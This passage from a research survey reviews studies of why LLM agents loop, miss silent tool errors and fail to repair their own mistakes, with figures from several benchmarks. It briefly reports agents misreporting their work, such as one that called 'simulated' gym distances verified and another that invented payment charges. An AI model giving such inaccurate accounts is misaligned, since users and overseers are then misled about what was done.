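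The benefits varied more in other environments. A version trained on pairs from more kinds of task cut the loop rate on a web research test from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, the same version still looped in 83.5% of runs, and the success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

### Loops inside a model's reasoning

A model can have the same difficulty before it takes any action. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. The researchers counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

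When each model always chose its most likely next token, all nine looped. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Both had learned to reason by *distillation*, or training on text from a stronger model. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher that wrote its training examples, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would not loop more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, and they identify two ways such errors can cause loops.

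One reason is that a model may choose an easy step that leads nowhere over a useful step that is hard to learn. Suppose a student model learns to imitate a teacher that takes the right step 70% of the time and goes back over earlier steps 30% of the time. The right step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of five possible steps it is. The best it can do is divide the 70% equally, which gives each step 14%. Going back is easy to recognise and keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most likely choice. In general, if the teacher goes back with probability p and the student can't distinguish between n useful steps, each useful step gets (1 − p)/n. When p is 30%, three indistinguishable steps are enough to make going back the most likely choice.

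In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to find its way through a simple graph. A path led from the start to a junction with five branches, only one of which reached the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. When the trained model always took its most likely step, it moved back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts. Choosing a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. With shorter branches, the model learned to identify the right one and the loops disappeared.

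The other cause is that a model's small errors tend to persist. In a second version of the task, the training examples chose a branch at random, followed it to the end and started again if it was wrong. There was nothing hard to learn, and a model that learned the task perfectly would give each branch a 20% chance. The trained model gave some branches slightly higher chances, and they were usually the same ones each time it came back to the junction. When it always took its most likely step, it visited one branch almost 12 times in an average attempt and reached the goal only 44% of the time. Copying its last choice would not explain why its second most likely branch also tended to stay the same, since it never took that branch.

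Real reasoning shows signs of both problems. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair up twelve letters to make two-letter words. It kept restating that the letters in each word were in alphabetical order and never moved on. The researchers cut its reasoning off just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. On another problem, the student reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. These examples fit both explanations, but real reasoning is too complicated to rule out other causes.

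A loop also becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. In the examples from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the model's confidence in its next token rose as the repetition went on, until it was close to 100%. Even its teacher, QwQ-32B, repeated the same line in all five attempts when the researchers gave it a piece of the student's reasoning that had already looped several times. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their addition task, where earlier errors made further errors more likely.

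### Why more randomness is only a partial remedy

The usual remedy is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, while at temperature 1 it samples from its learned probabilities, so it will eventually do something other than repeat itself. Loops largely disappeared from the AIME responses at higher temperatures.

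The learned probabilities are still wrong. In the example with five branches, the student at temperature 1 takes the right branch 14% of the time, compared with 70% for its teacher. It gets out of the loop, but wastes many steps first. In a version of the graph task whose training examples sometimes explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 reached the goal in 72% of attempts. Its paths averaged 67 steps, while a perfect student's would average 25. The distilled AIME models also wrote longer responses than their teacher, even when they had stopped looping.

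Raising the temperature works well when the model's errors are small. In the version with random choices, where the model was only slightly off, every temperature above zero the researchers tried raised success to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the paths were as short as they should be. For larger errors, Pipis and colleagues suggest changing the training, for instance by adding hints to the teacher's examples at the points the student finds hard.

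Changing the temperature has had mixed results with agents. Duan and colleagues reduced their coding model's loop rate from 13.7% to 8.2% by adjusting the temperature during a run. On CodeGym, a fixed temperature of 0.7 raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 63.3%, perhaps because its runs became longer. Its success rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%, which is another reason to doubt that loops were limiting its performance.

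### How reinforcement learning can produce repetition

Training can also create repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models on multi-turn tasks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated online shop. In the simpler tasks, the models improved at first and then collapsed. When choosing between two gambles, they reasoned in varied ways early in training but later wrote nearly the same phrases every time. The researchers call this the *Echo Trap*.

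They attribute this to training that rewards whatever reasoning happened to precede a success. The model uses that reasoning more often, tries fewer alternatives, and then learns from its own increasingly uniform attempts. Rewards became less varied before performance dropped. In one navigation task, the variation fell sharply at training step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the half of tasks with the most varied outcomes prevented that collapse. Performance did not collapse in the online shop, possibly because the model already did well there at the start.

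An Echo Trap differs from a reasoning loop in that the repetition is mainly between runs. A model could write a short, sensible-looking paragraph without repeating itself within a run, yet write the same paragraph for every task. *RAGEN-2* (2026) calls this *template collapse* and tests for it by checking whether reasoning can be matched to the task that produced it. With 64 tasks to choose from, fully collapsed reasoning is matched correctly only 1.56% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

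An agent with such fixed reasoning is poorly equipped to notice that its last action achieved nothing. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of reward affects how often agents repeat actions. Agents that learned from task success alone had a repeated-action rate of 63.4%, compared with 24.9% for agents whose training also encouraged exploration. This shows that a different training objective can make repetition much less common, though it doesn't show that rewarding success made repetition worse than before training.

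## Why do agents fail to notice errors?

An error message makes a failure easy to notice, but many failures come without one. A search may return an out-of-date price, or a booking may go through for the wrong day. Agents often carry on after such errors, even when something in their context contradicts what they believe. The three main explanations are that agents react to error messages but don't check the content of results, that they trust their tools and their own work too much, and that they lose track of the evidence in a long context.

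### An experiment with faulty tools

Kraishan broke tools on purpose to see what agents would do. He used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use in which agents manage files, trade shares, book travel or control a car. In each trial, his software inserted one of four faults or none:

- *timeout*: the call fails with a message that it took too long;
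- *missing tool*: the agent gets a message that the tool is no longer available;
- *schema drift*: the tool rejects the call because of an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter;
- *silent corruption*: the call works, but the agent receives a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

Kraishan tested a reasoning model and an instruct model from each of three families (Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen) on four types of fault. Only one of these, silent corruption, produces no obvious error. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the run. Of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan excluded those in which the agent never triggered the planned fault, leaving 1,694.

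He scored four things separately:

- *Noticing*: did the agent treat the result as a problem? A language model judged this from the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there was a fault. It agreed with Kraishan's own reading in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both of them coded.
- *Replanning*: did the agent's next action differ from the call that had the fault?
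- *Recovery*: did the simulated environment end in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model?
- *Repetition*: did the agent call the same tool three or more times in a row after the fault?

Agents noticed loud failures in 91.3% of trials and quiet ones, where a call returned a wrong value, in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the corresponding call had worked, so some of their reports of quiet failures may have been coincidental. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the quiet-failure trials anyway, the wrong value alerted them in only about 44% of the remaining trials. The same calculation gives 88% for loud failures.

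The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of each other, although each fault calls for a different response. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it needs another tool if the first is gone, and a different call if a parameter has been renamed. Timeouts and corruption typically occurred at the same point, the second step, so timing can't explain the gap between them. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error channel (the message reporting a failure) than to the content of the result. To catch a corrupted value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, such as the fact that a car's fuel level can't exceed the capacity of its tank.

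### What the faults cost

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, even when nothing goes wrong. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline for judging recovery. After a timeout, agents reached the fault-free state in 59.6% of trials, and most of the mismatches would have occurred without the timeout.

| Fault | Noticed | Ended in the fault-free state | Same tool three times in a row | Identical call three times in a row | Extra steps |
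|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | – | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 1.1% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.1% | 1.47 |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.8% | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. After a fault, agents often called the same tool again, but they rarely repeated the call exactly.

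The recovery score misses the main effect of silent corruption, so silent corruption looks almost harmless in this table. Kraishan changed the value the agent read but not the underlying data. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the customer, the account is still in the right state, so the agent counts as having recovered.

Kraishan's study gives only weak evidence that noticing a problem helps agents recover. They recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of the others. That comparison is misleading, because the fault they missed most often did little damage to the final state. Among trials with the same fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. Allowing for differences between models as well lowered the ratio to 1.29, which could be due to chance, and models that notice more may just be better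 at the tasks.

### Reasoning models and their instruct siblings

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with the instruct model from its own family on the same tasks and faults. Over 450 pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often, even though they can think about a result before acting on it. They replanned 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within the range of chance.

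The gap in noticing errors was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek figure was too uncertain to count as a difference. Only the Qwen family showed a reliable difference in replanning. Kraishan suggests that the reasoning phase helps a model think of another action more than it helps the model check a result.

The scoring could also have produced part of this pattern. Kraishan judged noticing by what the agent wrote, so a model that spotted a problem and changed course without comment would count as replanning but not as noticing. The replanning score is also hard to interpret after a quiet failure. An agent that misses a wrong value normally goes on to its next step, which counts as replanning because it differs from the previous call. After a timeout, repeating the call is often sensible but counts as a failure to replan.

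The recovery result doesn't depend on either score, and it shows no benefit from reasoning. However, it comes from only three pairs of models, and the reasoning models could use at most 2,048 tokens to think. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote some of its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The study gives reason not to assume that reasoning models are safer when tools fail, but it can't establish that reasoning makes models less likely to notice errors.

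### Errors that agents make themselves

In Kraishan's experiment, the faults came from the tools. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' own mistakes in 2,518 runs, mostly of command-line work and software repair. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, so a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong did not count.

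In runs where agents made a mistake, they never detected the first one in 38.5% of these runs and completed the task in 30.5%. If they did detect it in the remaining 61.5%, at least half of those runs still failed. Noticing an error is therefore not enough to recover from it. In the SecondChance experiments, some agents were told that an earlier action was wrong, which separates the problem of recovering from an error from the problem of noticing it.

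In software repair, agents were poor at recognising their own mistakes but often recovered, because feedback from the environment exposed problems they had missed. In command-line tasks, they were more likely to notice that something was wrong but stayed stuck without such feedback. A failing test can reveal an error that an agent would otherwise miss, so an agent's apparent ability to notice errors depends partly on how much feedback its tools provide.

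*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example of an error that triggered no error message. A user wanted a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan. In a single step, the agent called one tool to convert this to dollars and another to set the limit. The first returned 2,857.14, but the second confirmed a limit of 20,000 because the agent had entered the unconverted amount. Both tools had worked correctly. The agent noticed its mistake by comparing the two results, then set the limit again.

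Such corrections are uncommon in small models. Li and Cai used GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to look for errors in Qwen3-8B's runs on two tests of tool use, including the one Kraishan took his tasks from. GPT-5.6 Terra found errors in 84% of the runs and judged that the agent later corrected 19% of the faulty steps. The 19% figure isn't directly comparable to Kraishan's noticing rates because it requires the agent to both notice an error and fix it.

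Whether an agent notices an error also seems to depend on where the error came from. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 conversations in which an assistant uses tools on a user's behalf. The conversations cover 10 subject areas and 88 tools. Some errors were inserted into the user's actions and others into the assistant's. The paper tests 12 models on two tasks. In the critique task, a model diagnoses errors in a conversation between other parties. In the self-reflection task, it has to find and repair mistakes in its own earlier tool use.

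The models reliably identified users' errors but struggled to identify the assistant's. They also did much worse at self-reflection than at critique. This gap alone doesn't prove that models overlook errors because they made them, since self-reflection also required a repair. There is independent evidence of such an effect in plain text, where it is called the self-correction blind spot. Inserted errors are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. A model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands a tool may still misunderstand the tool when it checks its work, but it may understand why an inserted mistake is wrong.

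### Evidence that agents leave unused

Wang and colleagues looked for missed evidence of errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task. Most of the runs came from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. In Magentic-One, one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. For each run, an annotator identified the earliest error that led to the failure and looked for anything that contradicted that error before the run failed.

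The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 32 of these the evidence was there even before the agent went wrong. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. Together, these make up 88% of the runs with evidence. In one of these runs, an agent assigned to verify an answer remarked that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

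The 19 runs with an acknowledgement are not really failures to notice. An agent, a tool or a separate check flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents retried, made a new plan or took some other measure in 34, but they never fully removed the error. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. In Magentic-One, the directing agent often noted a loop in its progress record, but the loop came back in a different form because the belief that caused it remained.

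The 88% figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample includes only failed runs. It leaves out runs in which an agent read the evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. Such runs seem to be common, since Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs included a recovery.

Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, for all the annotation, and no humans checked its judgements about evidence. They compared the step it labelled as the original error with earlier human labels for 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, but the human annotators had marked the decisive mistake, which can come later than the original error. Claude also had the information that each run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to find.

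The systems are also older, and some runs ended for reasons unrelated to the agents' judgement. In more than half of the Magentic-One runs in the sample, the model provider's content filter blocked a request, the directing agent crashed, and the harness produced a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those agents might have used the evidence if they had kept running.

### Early errors and late symptoms

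Sometimes an error shows no sign until it is too late. In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the first sign of trouble typically came several steps after the decisive error. Until then, an agent could discover the error only by checking something that seemed fine, such as whether it was in the right folder.

Later in the run, agents received error signals about as often in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%), so a lack of warnings doesn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues also classified the causes of the decisive errors. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted information available to it. In another 32.8%, it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill, and the remaining 9.4% were mostly due to obstacles in the environment. The most common single cause was acting on an unverified assumption (30.7%).

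In one such run, an agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. It next tried to create the folder without sudo and then, only if that succeeded, to set up a user group with sudo. The same message came back, which shows that the agent had reached the second step and so had created the folder.

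The agent took the message as further proof that it could not create folders. It eventually built the shared folder inside the administrator's home folder and checked the permissions. The output listed the correct permissions and also the folder's location, which was wrong. The agent had noticed the error message but misread it, and when it checked its work, it looked only at the permissions.

These errors are also hard for a second model to catch. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no recovery. It identified 18.2% of the runs that had when told only the task's name, and 28.8% when also told the task's main requirements. Its warnings were usually correct but rarely came before that point.

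Knowing the requirements helped the second model most with errors it rarely detected without them. When the agent had neglected a requirement, detection rose from 3% to 22%. For obstacles in the environment, which tend to produce error messages, it rose only from 38% to 42%. A reader therefore needs to know what a result should look like to see that it is wrong. Even with the requirements, the second model missed most of the failed runs, so much of the difficulty must lie in recognising the error, regardless of who reads the record.

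### Do agents respond only to error messages?

Kraishan's idea that agents respond to the error channel fits several of these results. It explains why agents detected three very different loud faults at almost the same rate, and why software agents recover from mistakes they recognise only after the environment gives feedback. It also fits the run with the missing sudo program, where the agent reacted to the presence of an error message but misunderstood it.

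However, agents do pay some attention to content. They reported problems about twice as often after a call returned a corrupted value as after a normal call. The idea also describes what agents do without explaining why. An agent might overlook a wrong value because it can't tell that the value is wrong, or because it never questions a result that comes without a warning.

### Do agents trust their tools too much?

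If agents overlook errors because they trust their tools, a warning should help them even if it contains no new information about the task. Kraishan tested this by prompting the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. This made no difference, as the models noticed 60.6% of quiet failures without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested a prompt that warned agents about tool failures and got a very different result. Their test, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that each need 5 to 15 tool calls. Some faults produce an error message, while others return a well-formed but wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock. The table shows how often agents completed the task when a tool returned a wrong value once but would have worked if called again.

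| Model | No fault, no warning | Wrong value, no warning | Wrong value, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 8.00% | 14.75% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50% | 9.50% | 9.25% |

Without a warning, a single wrong value made most runs fail. Explicit errors that went away on a retry caused far fewer failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed 59.75% of the tasks with such errors. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to agents trusting corrupted results too much. The results for Gemini and Claude support this explanation, because both did better with a warning even though the tools and wrong values were the same. They must have been able to handle many of the faults but did not do so unprompted.

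The warning probably made Claude more likely to try again as well as to question odd results, so better error detection may not explain all of the improvement. The warning also raised Claude's success rate after a one-off explicit error from 49.00% to 75.50%, and an explicit error is hard to miss.

Several differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. Kraishan tested only one model family, using the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured what the agent wrote rather than whether it finished the task. His corrupted values may also have been more believable, since a share price that is 20% too high could be real, whereas a negative stock count is impossible. Kraishan mentions earlier work in which a short warning did help, but those models judged one result at a time, while his agents had to spot the problem during a longer task. The warning didn't help MiniMax-M2.7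 in ToolMaze either, so over-trust can't be the whole explanation for every model.

The results from ReflecTool-Bench suggest that agents may also trust their own work too much. A model that can diagnose errors in someone else's conversation has at least some of the knowledge it needs to find its own, so error messages alone don't easily explain why it misses them.

### Does the evidence get lost in a long context?

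An agent may also miss evidence of an error because the evidence is surrounded by thousands of words of other material. If so, agents would notice errors easily in short runs and miss more of them as the run grows.

Agents also miss errors in short runs. Kraishan's corrupted values typically appeared at the second step, and agents still missed 41% of them. In Wang and colleagues' results, the CaptainAgent runs had a median of only nine steps, yet 64% of them contained evidence against the error. Even if all seven runs in which agents used such evidence were CaptainAgent runs, agents didn't act on it in about 30 of the 59.

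Errors may be harder to notice in longer runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in completed runs. The best accuracy was 26.8% for software repair and 32.3% for command-line tasks, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Part of that decline is unavoidable, because a run of 200 steps has ten times as many possible answers as a run of 20. Finding the exact step is also harder than noticing that something has gone wrong.

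The same researchers trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to find mistakes, and it did better than the much larger models. The records must therefore contain evidence that the larger models miss, and training can improve a model's ability to find it.

A long context more convincingly explains why an agent forgets something it read much earlier. Neglected requirements caused 14.9% of the decisive errors in Zhao and colleagues' study, and an agent could plausibly forget an instruction after dozens of tool calls. But half of the decisive errors came by step 7, when the instructions were still fairly recent. A direct test would be to give agents the same wrong value at step 2 and at step 50 of otherwise similar tasks and compare how often they notice it.

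## Can agents repair an error once they know about it?

An agent that knows something has gone wrong still has to find the wrong step, work out what that step changed, reverse the change and finish the task. Knowing where the mistake is helps a good deal when it is in written reasoning, but when the mistake was made with tools, many models leave the damage in place even when they have instructions for repairing it.

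### Correcting a line of reasoning

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the five, people marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly on where it was. GPT-4, the best model tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of the solutions.

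To test correction, the researchers deleted the first wrong step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then wrote a different step in its place and completed the solution. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step instead corrected 5% to 22%, so part of the improvement came from trying again.

Most wrong answers therefore stayed wrong even with the correct location of the error. The method also did some of the repair by removing the wrong step from PaLM 2's input. Repair is usually harder for agents. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong action can alter the environment and affect the steps that follow.

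### Resuming from another agent's error

SecondChance, the test by Dokme and colleagues, measures this harder kind of repair. Ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) first attempted 487 tasks. From their runs, the researchers selected 129 *checkpoints*, each just after an agent had made an error that changed something. Of these, 38 came from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a bank or telephone company. Another 37 came from BFCL, the Berkeley test that Kraishan also used, and 54 came from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps.

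Twelve models then resumed from the checkpoints in 5,760 runs. Ten were the open-weight models and two were from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6.1 Sol, which did not run AppWorld. Each model started from every checkpoint four times: without help, with a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake, with the location of that action, and with a repair plan. The plan explained what the action had changed, how to undo it if the researchers had found a way, and when to involve the user.

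The table shows how many runs corrected the error, with the number of complete recoveries in brackets.

| Tasks | Runs at each level | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 455 | 9 (8) | 11 (9) | 14 (11) | 54 (17) |
| BFCL | 444 | 11 (7) | 11 (7) | 11 (5) | 72 (37) |
| AppWorld | 538 | 8 (7) | 11 (11) | 8 (8) | 25 (18) |

The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a plan. In BFCL, telling models that there was an error, or where it was, did not change the number of corrected runs. In τ²-bench, each level of help raised GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of complete recovery, from 21% without help to 24% with a notice, 29% with the location and 34% with a plan. The other eleven models corrected no τ²-bench errors until they had a plan.

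A model that knows where its error is may still not know what was wrong with the action. If it misread the customer's request the first time, it may misread it the same way again. The plan removes that difficulty, but the error still went uncorrected in nearly nine in ten runs with a plan.

### One checkpoint in detail

One τ²-bench checkpoint comes just after an agent has turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. The harness restores the account in that state, and a new model takes over the conversation. To recover completely, the new model has to turn roaming off on that line, fulfill the customer's request and admit the mistake.

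When given the location, GPT-6.1 Sol reversed the change and then reported it, which took 14 model calls. When given the plan, it explained the mistake and asked for the customer's agreement before fixing it, which took 18. Both count as complete recoveries because Dokme and colleagues require the agent to disclose the error but not to ask before fixing it. They reason that the fix only restores what the customer already had.

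The scores depend heavily on whether a recovery counts only if the agent explained the error and obtained agreement before acting. The researchers ran the test three times on each of 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a known fix. When told where the error was, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered completely in 32 of 54 runs, but only two of those recoveries met the stricter rule. When given a plan that included a reminder to ask for agreement, it made 44 complete recoveries, and 43 of them met the rule.

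Other models sometimes made the error worse. Some turned on roaming for the wrong line and never corrected it, but instead turned it on again for the same line or bought extra data for it.

### Fixing the error, finishing the task and telling the user

An agent can do any one of these without the others. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place. Dokme and colleagues added GPT-5.5 for the 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a known fix. Without help, it passed the task's test in 36 of 54 runs but corrected none of the errors. When given the error's location, it passed in 34 and corrected one. GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 50 without help and corrected 27. Task success alone would show that GPT-6.1 Sol did better, but not that GPT-5.5 corrected no errors without help.

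Llama-3.3-70B shows the reverse. With a plan, it corrected ten of the 38 τ²-bench errors but completed no recovery, because it did not meet the customer's request in any of the ten cases.

Admitting an error is also a poor guide to whether the agent has fixed it. On the τ²-bench checkpoints with a known fix, a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, told the customer about the error in 61% of its runs with a plan but corrected it in none of them. In runs without a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the error 74% of the time. No other model in the main study did so in more than 6% of these runs, even though two-thirds of them included a notice about the error or gave its location.

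### Why a repair plan is often not enough

Dokme and colleagues also gave the ten open-weight models more help on 18 BFCL checkpoints. In one condition, they listed the exact tool calls that would fix the error, so the model only had to copy them. In another, the harness made the calls itself and added them to the history. Each condition had 180 runs.

| Starting point | Runs with the error corrected at the end | Runs that completed the task |
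|---|---|---|
| Error in place, no help | 4 | 3 |
| Error in place, repair plan | 48 | 27 |
| Error in place, exact calls supplied | 74 | 33 |
| Error already corrected by the harness | 163 | 83 |
| Fresh start, no error | – | 64 |

More than half of the runs in which the model had the exact calls for the fix still ended with the error uncorrected, so a missing description of the fix can't explain these failures. Some models may have gone on to the user's next request without making the calls, and others undid their own repair. Across all the BFCL checkpoints, 84 runs with a plan corrected the error, and 13 of them later reversed the correction. Models also undid the harness's correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

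The last two rows show that much of the difficulty is unrelated to recovery. These models completed the task in only 64 of 180 runs from a fresh start, so even full help with the error would not have made them succeed most of the time. They did slightly better from the corrected state, perhaps because part of the task was already done, but the difference could be due to chance.

### How far the SecondChance results apply

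The low overall rates include errors that nobody could have fixed. GPT-6.1 Sol faced 37 of the 57 checkpoints with a known fix. With a plan, it corrected the error at 81% of these and recovered completely at 54%, compared with 27% overall. But six of the twelve models recovered completely at fewer than 10% of the fixable checkpoints in τ²-bench and BFCL. Twelve of the 57 fixable errors were never corrected by any model.

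The researchers chose checkpoints to cover different kinds of error and considered only errors that left a detectable change, so the results don't show how often agents recover in ordinary use. Most models also started from a history written by another model. This could make recovery harder, because the new model has to follow an unfamiliar plan, or easier, because it may be less likely to persist in the mistake.

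The reasoning settings may also have limited some models' performance. Dokme and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort and switched reasoning off for GPT-5.4 mini and the Qwen3 models. Longer reasoning might have helped them work out what was wrong with an action once they knew where it was.

### Models that resume their own failed runs

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of inherited histories in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They collected 619 failed runs in which six models operated a desktop computer using screenshots. For each run, people identified the decisive error and repaired any unrelated earlier ones. The same model then resumed its own run at one of six points, from immediately after the error to 25 steps later. The table shows how often four of the models then completed the task.

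| Model | No help | Notice | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

Here, telling the stronger models where the error began helped much more than telling them only that one had occurred. That fits the τ²-bench results for GPT-6.1 Sol and suggests that capable models can use information that weaker ones can't. Hu and colleagues' hint also included more information, since it named the application where the error began and the type of error as well as the step. Even with this hint, every model failed in most runs. Each model was tested on tasks it had already failed once, and GPT-5.5 normally completes 85% of tasks in this environment, so its figures probably describe some of the hardest cases.

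The kind of help that worked depended on the kind of error. Immediately after the error, agents recovered 48 times without help, and 33 of those recoveries followed slips such as a wrong click, which agents could see on the screen. Telling agents that there was an error mainly helped with misreadings, because it prompted them to look again. No agent recovered from a planning error without help. Telling agents where the error was led to 23 further recoveries, 19 of them from planning errors.

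Robots seem to recover often from visible failures. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), leading models controlled robots in 12 sets of tests. On average, they recovered from 37.7% of failed actions within ten further actions and from 63.7% by the end of the run. Runs with more failed actions succeeded less often: 85.7% of runs with none succeeded, 72.0% with one or two, and 48.5% with three or more. Harder tasks presumably produce more failed actions, so the failures may not have caused the whole decline.

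Errors are harder to repair once they have spread. In one of Hu and colleagues' desktop runs, an agent auditing a user's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and invented charges instead. It saved the false figures in a memo, and about 50 steps after the error the same figures appeared in a draft post. Editing the post would leave the memo wrong, and the agent could get the true figures only by going back to the payment records.

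When an error had crossed from one application to another, agents without help returned to the application where it began in only 33% of runs. This rose to 39% when agents were told there was an error, and to 93% when they were told where it was. An agent that returns to the right application still has to work out what it should have done there, and only about one in ten of the runs that returned recovered, whatever help the agent had. Most of these runs used weaker models, so the figure probably understates what the best models can do.

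Delay also made recovery less likely. Without help, GPT-5.5 recovered in 25.9% of runs when it resumed immediately after the error and 14.3% when it resumed 15 steps later. No model recovered when it resumed 25 steps after the error. By then the context, which held only the latest 20 screenshots, no longer included the one showing the error. The damage also had more time to spread, but the earlier decline was gradual, so Hu and colleagues think the missing screenshot was an important cause of the final drop.

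### The leftovers of a failed attempt

A record of a failed attempt can help an agent repair its error, but it can also do harm. In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta had GPT-4o mini attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, then started other models from the state its failed attempts had left behind. The average score fell from 26.3% on the original tasks to 11.2%.

Part of this drop must come from the choice of tasks, because the ones GPT-4o mini failed are harder than average. But the choice of tasks could explain the whole drop only if GPT-4o mini had solved at least 17% of the original tasks. That seems unlikely, because it is a much weaker model than GPT-5, which solved only 20.2%.

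Letta then varied what the new model was given. Scores were lower than on a clean start when the model received only the altered files, lower still when it also received a summary of the earlier actions, and lowest when it received the full list of actions. The list seems to have misled the models, even though it shows what has already been tried, as wrong totals in the history did in Sinha and colleagues' addition task.

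An agent that inherits a half-finished payment needs to know that someone has already tried to pay, so the history shouldn't be deleted every time. It may be better to keep a record of what changed and discard the reasoning that led to the mistake, but Letta's summaries show that a shortened record can still do harm. Letta develops systems for managing agents' context, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

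The models in this test are now old. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 83.4% from a clean start on a later version of the tasks, according to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Hu and colleagues show that newer models still struggle to resume a failed run. But every model they tested could see at least part of its history, so their results don't establish whether seeing the failed actions still hurts newer models.

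### Whether recovery is a separate ability

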